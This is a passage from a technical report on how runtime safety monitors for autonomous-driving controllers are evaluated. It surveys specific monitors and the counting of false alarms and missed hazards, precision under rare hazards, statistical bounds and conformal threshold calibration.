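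The reported precision on the motorway is about 96% from step 10. This figure is an average weighted by the numbers of safe and unsafe trips, and 941 of the 1,000 trips were safe. With 46 false alarms and 40 predicted collisions, about half the alarms would have interrupted trips that were going to end safely. A version that counted how often the car had been in each group became more accurate late in the trip, but raised 67 false alarms under the cautious rule.

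In this experiment, a false alarm is an alarm on a trip that ended without a collision. The researchers could tell which alarms were false because they let every trip run to its end, whatever the monitor predicted. Alarms on near misses also count as false, even though many passengers would have wanted the car to brake.

### Unfamiliar images and unfamiliar neuron activity

SMARLA learns from crashes, which are rare with a good controller. A *misbehaviour predictor* needs no crashes because it learns only what normal driving looks like. Stocco and Tonella worked on one that monitors the camera images of a simulated car in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*. The car's controller learned to keep its lane by imitating a human driver in sunny weather. It takes the bends at 30 mph in sunshine but can leave the track in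 heavy rain.

Their predictor uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers (16 in the best version) and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on sunny images, it rebuilds sunny images well and rainy ones less well. The score is the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers fitted a statistical distribution to the scores of normal images and took its 95th percentile, so by design about 5% of normal images trigger an alarm.

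The score measures how unfamiliar an image is, and unfamiliar scenes are often harmless. A long shadow across the road might push the score over the threshold while the controller steers through it without trouble. The alarm is then a false positive, even though the monitor correctly detected an unfamiliar image. Stocco and Tonella attribute the high false alarm rate mainly to imbalance in the training images, where some normal scenes are rare. False alarms also occur when the compressed code is too small, because the autoencoder then rebuilds even normal images badly, but with too large a code it may rebuild unfamiliar images well and miss the hazard.

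To find the harmless cases, Stocco and Tonella compared the score with how well the car was driving. On one track, they treated an alarm as probably false if the car was within 1.5 metres of the centre of the road. They also tried using the controller's uncertainty, which they estimated by running the network 128 times on the same image, with random parts switched off each time, and measuring how much the steering angle varied. They then retrained the monitor on the alarms they had judged probably false. Some of those alarms may have been correct, since a car can still be well centred just before it fails to turn into a bend.

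A *neuron-activation monitor* checks for unfamiliar activity inside the controller's own network. Cheng (2020) describes how to build one in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*. Engineers run every training image through the network and record the values of the neurons in a layer near the output. The simplest version stores each neuron's lowest and highest values and warns when a new image produces a value outside that range. Another version records only whether each neuron is above or below a set level, and warns when a new image produces a combination that no training image did.

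Small changes in the light over the day caused false alarms on a laboratory race track. To prevent these, Cheng calculates how far each neuron's value could move if the input changed by up to a chosen amount, and stores this wider range for every training image. A warning then proves that no training image lies within that amount of the new one. The false-positive rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same. Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary and gives no detection figures. Some monitors that raised no false alarms also gave hardly any warnings.

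The proof is about whether a scene resembles the training data, and a scene that does can still be dangerous. Cheng also counts errors differently from Stocco and Tonella. A false positive on the race track is a warning given while the vehicle is still in the conditions it was designed for, regardless of how well it is driving. A warning about ice therefore counts as correct even if the car crosses the ice without slipping.

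### When the stated reasoning and the trajectory disagree

Some recent driving models output their reasoning as text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for example, produces a sentence describing its planned action and the reason for it, together with a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. If the sentence describes a stop but the trajectory continues through the junction, something has gone wrong, and a monitor can detect the mismatch without knowing which is right. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tests this idea on 150 pairs of sentences and trajectories from simulated drives.

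They first checked the sentences by hand and rejected 50. Most of these described something the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. They tested the monitors only on the other 100 pairs. A vehicle on the road would have to do this screening automatically.

The monitor passes the sentence and the trajectory to a language model, which rates their agreement from 1 to 5, and it raises an alarm at 2 or below. The ratings depend heavily on how the monitor presents the trajectory. In one case the driving model's sentence described a slight move left to avoid a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matched the sentence. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, adding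 such lane measurements cut the alarms on consistent pairs from 15 to 4 out of 74 and raised the number of detected inconsistencies from 18 to 21 out of 26.

The monitor raised 25 alarms, of which 21 correctly detected that the model wasn't doing what it had announced and 4 were errors. The researchers also had people label each trajectory as safe or unsafe, and only 7 of the 25 alarms concerned an unsafe one. The other 18 were false alarms from a passenger's point of view, since most of the departures the monitor correctly detected were harmless.

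Even so, the consistency monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories among the 100, more than a monitor based on unfamiliar images. For that comparison, Yu and colleagues adapted two versions of SelfOracle, the misbehaviour predictor that Stocco and Tonella had set out to improve. One version flagged 3 of the 9 and raised 16 false alarms on the 91 safe trajectories, and the other flagged none and raised 3 false alarms. Nine cases are very few, and SelfOracle may do better in the simulator it was designed for. Of 15 more unsafe trajectories that the researchers picked by hand from hazardous scenes, the consistency monitor flagged 7, and the two SelfOracle versions flagged 1 and 2.

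Speed is a practical obstacle because the driving model makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, while one of the language models took a median of 3.75 seconds per verdict and another took about 30 seconds. The researchers did not time Opus 5.5. A model that returns probabilities instead of writing text took about 0.1 seconds. It flagged the same number of unsafe trajectories but raised false alarms on 38 of the 91 safe ones.

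### What happens when the traffic gets more complicated

A learned monitor can do well in one scene and badly in a slightly harder one. In a bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) trained monitors for three simulated scenes in which a moving car had to avoid a parked one. Each monitor was a single decision tree that used recent observations to predict whether the cars would collide a set number of steps later. An alarm made the moving car brake. Cluitmans improved the trees in rounds, using the errors of one version to train the next.

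In the simplest scene, very few runs ended in a collision and the share of runs with an alarm stayed stable. As the scenes became more complex, the share with an alarm grew very high relative to the share with a collision. Cluitmans attributes this to *overfitting*, in which a model learns accidental details of its training runs and then reacts to them elsewhere. The alarm share is not a false-positive rate, because some of the alarms prevented collisions. A low collision rate is also weak evidence on its own, because a monitor that brakes in every run would have one too. The thesis concludes that complex scenes call for a different type of model.

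In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) combine a more capable model with a search for the situations it gets wrong. They tested it on Apollo, Baidu's complete driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Apollo processed the simulated camera and LiDAR data itself, so the test included its perception errors. EvoEye's monitor reads four kinds of messages inside Apollo: the detected objects, their predicted paths, the planned trajectory and the control commands. It uses the last five frames, about a quarter of a second of driving, to score the risk of a collision within three seconds. The network has only about 25,000 parameters and runs in 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

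The tests used two scenarios. In the first, Apollo drives on a motorway among six vehicles that cut in or brake suddenly, and 20 parameters set their positions, speeds and timing. In the second, it crosses a junction without a protected green phase while five vehicles turn or cross. This scenario has 10 parameters. The researchers ran 12 hours of randomly chosen simulations for each scenario. They trained the monitor on the first six hours and used the rest to set thresholds and test it. Every frame in the three seconds before a collision counted as unsafe and every other frame as safe.

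They set one threshold for a false-positive rate of 5% of safe frames and another for 1%. At the 5% setting, the monitor detected 48.9% of the unsafe frames on the motorway and 64.8% at the junction. A time-to-collision rule detected none on the motorway and 35.0% at the junction. An autoencoder that used the same messages as EvoEye detected 11.1% and 23.4%, which again suggests that unfamiliarity is a weak guide to danger.

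The search then ran for six hours per scenario. For every simulated trip, the software calculates how far the monitor's score was from the truth, averaged over all frames. A safe frame with a score of 0.8 adds an error of 0.8, and an unsafe frame with a score of 0.1 adds 0.9, so the search targets both false alarms and missed hazards. To choose the next trip, the software picks an earlier one at random and examines the errors of trips with similar parameters. If those errors are large or vary a lot from trip to trip, it is likely to try another trip with similar parameters. Otherwise, it usually picks a new one from anywhere in the scenario. After every 20 trips, it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors.

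The table compares the monitor before and after the search. The last column is worked out from the reported recall, precision and number of frames.

| Scenario and target rate | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 5% | 48.9% → 56.4% | 21.7% → 24.8% | 7.0% → 6.8% |
| Motorway, 1% | 25.0% → 32.3% | 34.8% → 40.7% | 1.9% → 1.9% |
| Junction, 5% | 64.8% → 75.0% | 71.1% → 68.5% | 4.8% → 6.2% |
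| Junction, 1% | 25.2% → 48.4% | 86.3% → 84.8% | 0.7% → 1.6% |

On the motorway, the monitor found more hazards without raising more false alarms. At the junction, part of the gain came from raising alarms more readily, since the actual false-positive rate at the 1% setting more than doubled. Measures that don't depend on a threshold also improved, so the gain didn't come only from accepting more false alarms to detect more hazards. Much of the gain at the junction came from having more data. Six further hours of random trips raised recall there from 25.2% to 42.0% at the 1% setting. But on the motorway, random trips lowered recall at both settings, and only the targeted search raised it.

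The researchers also built a *hard set* from the unsafe frames that the original monitor had missed and the safe frames from the same trips. The original monitor's recall on this set is zero by construction, so almost any retrained monitor would improve on it, and it is more useful to compare ways of collecting the data. At the 5% setting, the targeted search raised recall to 31.2% on the motorway and 47.9% at the junction, compared with 13.5% and 38.8% for random trips and 12.9% and 30.2% for a search for collisions. At the 1% setting, the targeted search reached 20.4% and 35.6%. Even after six hours of targeted search, the retrained monitor still missed most of the unsafe frames in the hard set.

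Rates per frame can be misleading about whole trips. On the motorway, the original monitor at the 5% setting raised at least one alarm before each of the 25 collisions. The reported precision implies that it also raised false alarms on 42 of the 50 trips without a collision. An average trip had more than 400 frames, so false alarms on a small share of frames were enough to affect most trips. At the 1% setting, the monitor caught 21 collisions and raised false alarms on 30 safe trips. Requiring three alarms in a row at that setting reduced these numbers to 16 collisions and 19 safe trips.

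This also affects how to read the warning times. Cheng and colleagues report a median warning time of 4.2 seconds on the motorway and 2.8 seconds at the junction, compared with 1.1 seconds at the junction for time to collision. But only the last three seconds before a collision were labelled unsafe, so at least half of the motorway warnings came in frames labelled safe. Some of these warnings may have picked up early signs of the crash, and others may have been false alarms on trips that happened to end in a crash.

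### Blind spots shared with the controller

A monitor is most useful if it fails in different situations from the controller. Suppose a controller gets into 100 hazards, and the monitor misses one in ten for reasons unrelated to the controller's errors. If 30 of the hazards instead come from a gap in the training data that affects both models, the monitor misses those 30 and about 7 of the other 70, so its recall falls from 90% to 63%.

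A model that learns from labelled trips has no examples of a kind of collision that never occurred in them. SMARLA is also limited by its only input, the controller's own Q-values. If the controller fails to detect a slow lorry, its Q-values will look like those for an open road. SMARLA ignores any combination of Q-values that was absent from the training trips and bases its prediction on the rest. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the car when this happened, but decided against it because such combinations were rare and the predictions were still correct without them. The confidence interval offers little protection because all the trees learned from samples of the same trips and can produce the same wrong prediction.

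Sharing training data with the controller is partly an advantage for monitors that detect unfamiliar scenes. Stocco and Tonella advise training the monitor on the same images as the controller, so that a scene missing from those images is new to both and sets off an alarm. However, the monitor can miss scenes that are in the data but that the controller learned to handle badly. If the human driver in the recordings always took one bend too fast, the controller may copy this, and the autoencoder raises no alarm because the bend is familiar. This risk follows from how the monitors work, and the advice is not evidence of how often it occurs.

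A monitor that checks stated reasoning against the trajectory has the same problem to a greater degree, because one network produces both. If the network mistakenly places a car from the next lane in its own, it may produce a sentence about keeping its distance and a trajectory that does so, and the monitor will find no contradiction. Even among the sentences that people had judged reliable, 2 of the 9 unsafe trajectories did exactly what the sentence said, so a perfect consistency monitor would have missed both.

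EvoEye is less exposed to Apollo's perception errors in one respect, because its labels come from the simulator's record of collisions. It could learn, for example, that crashes often follow when an object keeps disappearing from Apollo's list. But its search only changes the positions, speeds and timing of other vehicles, so a longer search would not reveal whether Apollo tends to overlook pedestrians at dusk.

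## How false positives and false negatives are counted

When a monitor intervenes, researchers cannot see what the controller would have done next. To count the monitor's errors, they have to reconstruct that outcome or use an observable substitute.

### Recovering the missing outcome

Terrosi and colleagues run every simulated trip twice, the first time with the monitor off. The car starts at one of 150 places in a virtual town, with a chosen amount of traffic and a fixed random seed, and the controller drives until it crashes or reaches its destination. The software records the starting conditions and every action the controller takes. The 150 starting places, four traffic levels and four seeds per level give 2,400 trips for each version of the controller.

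The second pass repeats the recorded actions under the same conditions with the monitor on, so a car that crashed in the first pass heads for the same crash. At first the software only logs the monitor's alarms. If the first pass ended in a crash, the software connects the monitor to the brakes two seconds before impact. If an alarm then stops the car in time, the run ends and counts as a prevented crash. Alarms before those two seconds count as false, as do all alarms on trips that ended without a crash.

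Connecting the monitor to the brakes late in the run keeps the crash in the test. If the monitor could brake from the start, one needless stop would put the car a few seconds behind its recorded schedule. The van it was going to hit might have driven off by then, leaving no hazard to test the monitor on.

The two-second window is based on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the time needed to detect a hazard and the braking distance. On a dry road, 1.4 seconds of warning is enough at that speed, so the window leaves some margin. The length of the window still affects the results. An alarm 2.5 seconds before a crash counts as false, but a three-second window would count the same alarm as correct.

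Apart from rear-end collisions, the method ignores how a false alarm affects the rest of the trip, such as by delaying the car so that it avoids a later hazard. The results also exclude what happens after a successful stop. All collisions count equally, whether the car scrapes a fence at 10 km/h or hits a group of pedestrians at 50 km/h.

A simpler method is to run each scenario with the monitor on and off and compare the outcomes. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes this as a way to measure both added safety and unnecessary interventions. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a small network that uses an end-to-end planner's internal outputs to estimate whether the planned path will lead to a collision. Braking to a standstill whenever the estimated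 risk was high cut one planner's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7% in simulated dangerous encounters. This kind of comparison can include crashes caused by the braking, but it doesn't show which alarms were needless. A test in which most runs end in a crash without the monitor also reveals little about ordinary traffic.

Xiong and colleagues also used recordings of real driving, where nobody can rerun the trip. They compared the planner's proposed path with the positions other road users later occupied, and labelled the plan a collision if the two overlapped. The weakness is that those road users were reacting to what the car actually did, and some of them would have braked or moved aside if it had followed the proposed path.

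### The formulas and their names

Once every case has a label, the rates are simple fractions. Let *TP* be the number of hazards for which the monitor raises an alarm in time and *FN* the number for which it doesn't. Let *FP* be the number of safe cases with an alarm and *TN* the number without. Then

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

false-positive rate = *FP* / (*FP* + *TN*)

precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

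coverage = crashes prevented / crashes that would have happened without the monitor

Suppose 40 of 1,000 trips would end in a crash without a monitor. The monitor raises an alarm in time on 36 of those trips and prevents 32 of the crashes, but it also raises an alarm on 48 of the 960 safe trips. Its recall is 90% (36 of 40), its coverage is 80% (32 of 40), and its false-positive rate is 5% (48 of 960). Its precision is 43% (36 of 84), so most of its alarms are false even though it raises none on 95% of safe trips.

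Other authors use the same words differently. In workshop slides from 2021, Terrosi and colleagues count a true positive only when the monitor prevents the crash, so their "recall" is this report's "coverage". Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, point out that "coverage" has another meaning in research on *selective prediction*, where a model does not have to answer every input. There it means the share of inputs the monitor lets through, so a monitor that never raises an alarm has full coverage.

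A positive is usually an alarm, but some research on detecting unfamiliar images reverses the labels and treats familiar images as positives. The "false-positive rate" in that research is the share of unfamiliar images that go undetected, which is a rate of missed detections in this report's terms. The perception software's own errors can also cause confusion. If an object detector overlooks a parked car, that is a false negative for the detector, and a monitor that flags the mistake has produced a true positive. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, write the detector's errors in capitals and the monitor's in lower case to distinguish them.

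### Frames, events, trips and kilometres

Terrosi and colleagues (2022) report false-alarm rates between 0.004 and 0.010, measured as the share of safe frames that a monitor flags. The simulation runs at 10 frames a second, so even a rate of 0.005 flags a safe frame every 20 seconds on average, or 180 an hour.

Flagged frames cluster, because whatever triggers a false alarm, such as a bush close to the kerb, usually stays in view for a while. A passenger would therefore feel fewer than 180 separate jolts. The table shows what the same rate of 0.005 means for false alarms of different lengths, assuming an average speed of 30 km/h and alarms that start at random times.

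| Length of each false alarm | Alarms per hour | Alarms per km | 10-minute trips with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (one frame) | 180 | 6 | nearly all |
| 1 s | 18 | 0.6 | 95% |
| 5 s | 3.6 | 0.12 | 45% |

Engineers therefore can't work out from the per-frame rate how often the car would brake. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026), which tests a warning flag for self-driving decisions, gives an example of the reverse problem. Two versions of the system each raised two false alarms in 703 frames of ordinary city driving. One of them keeps the flag up until the risk falls below a second, lower threshold, so its flag was up in 1.4% of frames, compared with 0.3% for the other. Counting frames makes that version look more than four times worse, even though the two are equally good when counted by event.

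Frame rate also affects the false-alarm count. The version with two thresholds raised 0.34 false alarms a minute in the city and 7.5 a minute on motorway recordings. Part of this gap may be due to frame rate, because the city data had 2 frames a second and the motorway data had 10. The system averages its risk estimate over past frames, so the average covers five times as much time at the lower rate, and a brief rise in risk is less likely to trigger an alarm. *Gating Before Commitment* therefore calls the comparison indicative only.

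Counting events requires a rule for where one event ends and the next begins. Each prediction by Xiong and colleagues covers a short period ahead, and these periods overlap, so one difficult situation can set off several alarms in a row unless the researchers merge them. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which introduced SelfOracle, groups frames into windows. The frames just before a failure form a *reaction period*, and the alarm has to come in the window before it, while there is still time to act. The frames just after a failure form a *healing period*, which the paper excludes because the car is still getting back onto the road. A longer reaction period makes the monitor's task harder, so recall figures are comparable only if the reaction periods match.

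Clustering affects missed hazards as well. In the case that Salvi and colleagues analyse, a car approaches a stopped one, and tracking software remembers a detected vehicle for a while even if the detector loses it. The tracker drops the vehicle after 9 missed frames in a row, and a crash follows after 5 more. They put the share of frames with a missed object at about 0.23. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be 0.23^14, or roughly one in a billion. If the detector misses the same car in every frame because it is dark, the probability is close to 0.23. The per-frame rate does not show which figure is closer to the truth. Salvi and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that every miss leads to a crash, which is safe for setting an upper limit but far too high as an estimate.

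Counting by trip measures how many journeys false alarms disturb, and the result can be far worse than the rate per frame suggests, as it was for EvoEye on the motorway. However, trips differ in length, so a monitor looks worse on long ones. Rates per kilometre are easier to compare with crash statistics, but a monitor that keeps stopping the car also reduces the distance driven. In a rate per hour, time spent waiting at red lights makes false alarms look rarer.

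### Why rare hazards lower precision

Precision depends on the monitor and also on how often hazards occur. If there are *h* hazards for every safe case, the formulas above combine into

precision / (1 − precision) = *h* × recall / false-positive rate

The left side is the number of correct alarms for each false one. If hazards become ten times rarer and the monitor's error rates stay the same, this number falls to a tenth of its value.

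The 2021 slides of Terrosi and colleagues illustrate the effect. They come from an earlier analysis than the 2022 paper, and the figures differ. The researchers tested one unchanged monitor with five successive versions of a controller, C1 to C5, and between the first and the last its precision fell from 0.63 to 0.10. The slides don't state how common hazards were, but rearranging the formula gives

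*h* = false-positive rate × precision / (recall × (1 − precision))

For C1 this is 0.0029 × 0.63 / (0.75 × 0.37), or one hazard for every 152 safe frames. For C5 it is 0.0058 × 0.10 / (0.74 × 0.90), or one for about every 1,150. The last column of the table is calculated from the error rates measured with C1 and the hazard frequency of C5.

| | C1 | C5 | C1's error rates, C5's hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
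| Recall | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| False-positive rate | 0.0029 | 0.0058 | 0.0029 |
| Safe frames per hazard | 152 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Precision fell mostly because the later controller got into trouble less often, as its developers intended. The drop in hazards alone would have lowered precision from 0.63 to about 0.18. The doubled false-positive rate accounts for the rest of the fall. If hazards had stayed as common as they were for C1, it would have lowered precision only to 0.46.

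In their slides, Terrosi and colleagues conclude more harshly that the monitor gets closer to random guessing the more the controller is trained. They base this on the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for random guessing, and which fell from 0.68 to 0.28. But the coefficient also falls when hazards become rarer. If the monitor had kept its C1 error rates, C5's rarer hazards alone would have lowered it to 0.37. With C5, the monitor was still more than 100 times as likely to raise an alarm in a dangerous case as in a safe one, whereas a monitor that guessed at random would be equally likely to raise one in either case.

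Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, has the opposite problem. It barely reflects the change, falling only from 0.995 with C1 to 0.994 with C5. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 0.999 with C5, higher than the real monitor.

The slides' precision figures are flawed because they count true positives and false negatives once per crash, but false positives and true negatives once per simulation step. A precision of 0.10 therefore means nine falsely flagged steps for each prevented crash. If those nine steps belonged to a single false alarm, half of the monitor's alarms would have been justified. The accuracy reported for C2 is also incompatible with its other figures. Those figures are therefore not reliable evidence that rare crashes lower precision, although they seem to show it even more clearly, with the same false-positive rate as C1 and a precision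 of only 0.14.

### What a threshold curve shows

A monitor that produces a score has a different recall and false-positive rate at every threshold. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. At the strictest threshold, the monitor never raises an alarm and both rates are zero. As engineers lower the threshold, both rates rise until the monitor raises an alarm in every case. A useful monitor's curve climbs steeply at first because the cases with the highest scores are mostly real hazards. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line.

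*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) is an early example from driving. It used a network's uncertainty about its own steering to predict crashes 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds ahead. Crashes were most likely three seconds after a peak in uncertainty. For that interval, one alarm threshold gave a recall of 73% and a false-positive rate of 28%. This is much better than chance, but it would be useless on the road. If one moment in a thousand came before a crash, only about one alarm in 380 would be correct.

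Researchers often summarise the ROC curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen safe case. The area is convenient for ranking monitors, but it gives weight to thresholds nobody would use. A driving monitor has to work at the far left of the curve, where the false-positive rate is a small fraction of one per cent, and a monitor with a larger total area can perform worse there.

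A *precision-recall curve* replaces the false-positive rate with precision, which depends on how common hazards are in the test data. At a threshold that caught half of all collisions, the monitor of Xiong and colleagues had a precision between 46.5% and 63.1% on real recordings, depending on the planner. In the simulator, where 50.4% of the samples were collisions, its precision was 95.0%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 2.7%. With the same error rates and collisions in only 1% of samples, precision would be about 16%. Precision measured on a test set with many crashes therefore has to be recalculated for ordinary driving.

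### Safety gained, hazard remaining, availability lost

All the rates so far measure how well the monitor performs as a classifier, not how its alarms affect the vehicle. Guerin and colleagues propose measuring the vehicle's performance instead. For each situation, engineers define a safety score and a mission score, which measures progress on the trip, and then compare the average scores.

- *Safety gain* is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
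- *Residual hazard* is the safety score that perfect perception would achieve minus the score with the monitor.
- *Availability cost* is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored vehicle. In the simplest version, a situation loses one safety point if the perception software makes an error and the monitor raises no alarm, and one mission point if the monitor raises an alarm when there is no error. If *e* is the share of situations with an error, safety gain equals *e* × recall and availability cost equals (1 − *e*) × false-positive rate, so the new measures add no information beyond *e*, recall and the false-positive rate.

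Counts of false positives and false negatives are more informative when they describe what happens to the car. Guerin and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. A neural network checks the camera image for pedestrians, and the car brakes if the network detects one in a zone ahead. The monitor stops the car if the image loses contrast or if a detected object appears too suddenly to be plausible. The researchers ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and blocked pixels, and scored them in two ways.

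| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good under the first method, catching about three quarters of the detector's errors while losing little driving time to false alarms. Under the second, it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. The results differ so much because a false alarm affects one frame in the first method but the rest of the trip in the second, where the car stops and never starts again. A car that drove on after a few seconds would lose far less than 80%. The simulation also stops the car instantly, which makes the monitor look better at preventing accidents than a real one would be.

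Unlike recall and coverage, safety gain can be negative. Guerin and colleagues found such cases with a drone that has to make an emergency landing. If the monitor rejects a good landing site and no other is available, the drone drops by parachute wherever it is. False alarms that caused rear-end collisions would reduce a driving monitor's safety gain in the same way, provided the simulation included the traffic behind.

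Salvi and colleagues applied the three measures to driving perception in 2025. Their monitor learns readable rules that use the weather, road type, time of day and image quality to predict when an object detector will miss something. Their results support their conclusion that the monitor preserves availability, but not their conclusion that it increases safety more than other monitors. For missed objects of any kind, the availability cost was 0.014, the safety gain 0.0175 and the residual hazard 0.397, so the monitor caught about 4% of the errors. For misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, the safety gain was zero. A monitor that guessed at random had a higher safety gain in both tests, but also a much higher availability cost.

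Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector does badly, which left little for the monitor to improve. A residual hazard of 0.397 is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Their figures are also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475.

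The measures are also used outside driving. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that three monitors stacked on a vision system for landing aircraft correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. Each added monitor caught some errors that the others had missed but also raised the availability cost.

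### How much driving it takes to bound an error rate

A monitor that has made no errors in a test may still make them, and the length of the test limits how often. The formula of Kalra and Paddock for failure-free miles, turned around, gives the limit. If a car has driven *n* kilometres without a certain error, the probability *p* of that error in each kilometre satisfies, with 95% confidence,

*p* < 3 / *n*, approximately

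A million kilometres without a missed hazard shows, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses fewer than about 3 hazards per million kilometres. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05. One error during the test raises this upper limit to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

Recall is harder to establish because only hazards count as trials. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, a monitor has to detect 29 hazards in a row, and for 99% it has to detect 299. If the controller gets into one hazard every 100,000 miles, reaching 299 would take about 30 million miles. Researchers therefore measure recall in simulators, where they can produce as many hazards as they like, though not necessarily in the proportions found on the road.

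Measuring the false-positive rate takes less driving than measuring the false-negative rate, since nearly all driving is safe, but published tests are often too short even for that. Xiong and colleagues compared monitors at settings that allowed 0.5, 1 or 2 false alarms a minute, which is too many for passengers to accept. They had only 50 minutes of driving, and even zero false alarms in that time would show only that the rate is below 3.6 an hour. *Gating Before Commitment* reports two false alarms in just under six minutes, which is compatible with any rate from 0.04 to 1.2 a minute. The percentages in Guerin and colleagues' pedestrian test correspond to about four prevented accidents out of eight, so the true share could be anywhere between 16% and 84%.

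These calculations treat the trials as independent. An hour of driving at 10 frames a second contains 36,000 frames, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, and a monitor that is right about one is usually right about the next. Counting each frame as a trial would therefore give a bound that is far too optimistic. Separate trips or encounters are closer to independent. As with crash statistics, the bound applies only to the software, roads and weather of the test.

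### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Engineers commonly choose a threshold by picking a point on the ROC curve with few missed hazards. That point may fit the test data by luck, and it comes with no guarantee for new situations. Choosing the threshold by *conformal calibration* provides such a guarantee and requires surprisingly little data.

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied conformal prediction to a system that warns drivers when another car is about to come too close. A prediction model estimates the closest distance over the next few seconds, and the system warns the driver if the estimate is below a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers collect situations that became dangerous and look at the distance the model predicted for each.

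With 19 dangerous situations, developers can set the threshold just above the largest of the 19 predicted distances. If a new dangerous situation is of the same kind, its predicted distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The monitor can miss it only if its predicted distance is the largest, so the probability of a miss is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however bad the prediction model is. In general, a limit of *ε* requires about 1/*ε* dangerous situations.

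A bad model causes false alarms. Suppose 18 of the predicted distances are below 4 metres, but in one case the model predicted that the other car would stay 15 metres away. The threshold then has to be above 15 metres, so the system gives warnings constantly in normal traffic. Luo and colleagues measured false-positive rates below 1% in many of their experiments, but the method doesn't guarantee a rate that low.

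Conformal calibration guarantees a 5% miss rate only as an average over all the sets of examples that the engineers might have collected. With 19 examples, about 38% of such sets lead to a threshold that misses more than 5% of hazards. Other sets lead to a stricter threshold, which brings the average to 5%, and an engineer with one set can't tell which kind it is. Because the guarantee is only an average, it requires fewer examples than certifying a fixed warning system in the usual sense. A fixed system that misses 5% of hazards has a 21% chance of catching 30 in a row, so 30 successes are not enough to certify it.

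Failures may also be correlated. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one potential collision, but that it could matter to a company with a large fleet, where one snowstorm might make the warning system fail in many cars at once. They found little correlation between failures in two real driving datasets. In aviation, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) calibrated a warning system for pilots on 50 simulated unsafe flights at a time and tested it on 500 others. The share of missed hazards stayed below the guaranteed limit.

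Engineers can use the same idea to limit false alarms by calibrating on normal runs instead of dangerous ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this for a two-armed robot. The software takes the highest smoothed anomaly score from each normal run and sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of these maxima exceed it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies the same kind of limit with a threshold that changes during a run. Because the limit applies to whole runs, it is much stricter than the same percentage of frames. For a car on ten-minute trips, false alarms on 1% of trips would mean one disturbed trip in about 17 hours of driving, whereas 1% of frames at 10 frames a second is 360 flagged frames an hour. Calibrating on normal runs requires no recorded failures, but it does not guarantee that the monitor will detect any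 particular share of hazards.

All these guarantees depend on *exchangeability*, which means that the old cases and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. This is a weaker condition than independence. Luo and colleagues argue that it can hold between a new traffic scene and a collection of scenes recorded at different places, even though moments within one scene resemble each other. Consecutive camera images clearly violate it. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos tested a conformal monitor for an emergency braking system in CARLA and acknowledges that successive images are correlated in time. He uses a short sliding window of images and assumes that exchangeability holds approximately within it.

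Gradual change also breaks exchangeability. *Foundational World Models* lists new surroundings, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons a guarantee may not carry over from calibration to use. Some newer methods tolerate limited departures from exchangeability or adjust as conditions change. According to *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), these methods repair the intervals around a model's forecasts but do not make a monitor's scores exchangeable. It also warns that a monitor can inherit correlated errors from a model that is still adapting if the two share scores.

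Retraining the controller changes the hazards it gets into. A threshold calibrated on hazards from C1 therefore has no guarantee for C5, and engineers would have to collect new hazards with C5. According to figures in the 2021 slides, hazards were more than seven times rarer with C5, so collecting the same number would take more than seven times as much driving.

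## What false alarms cost and how they are reduced

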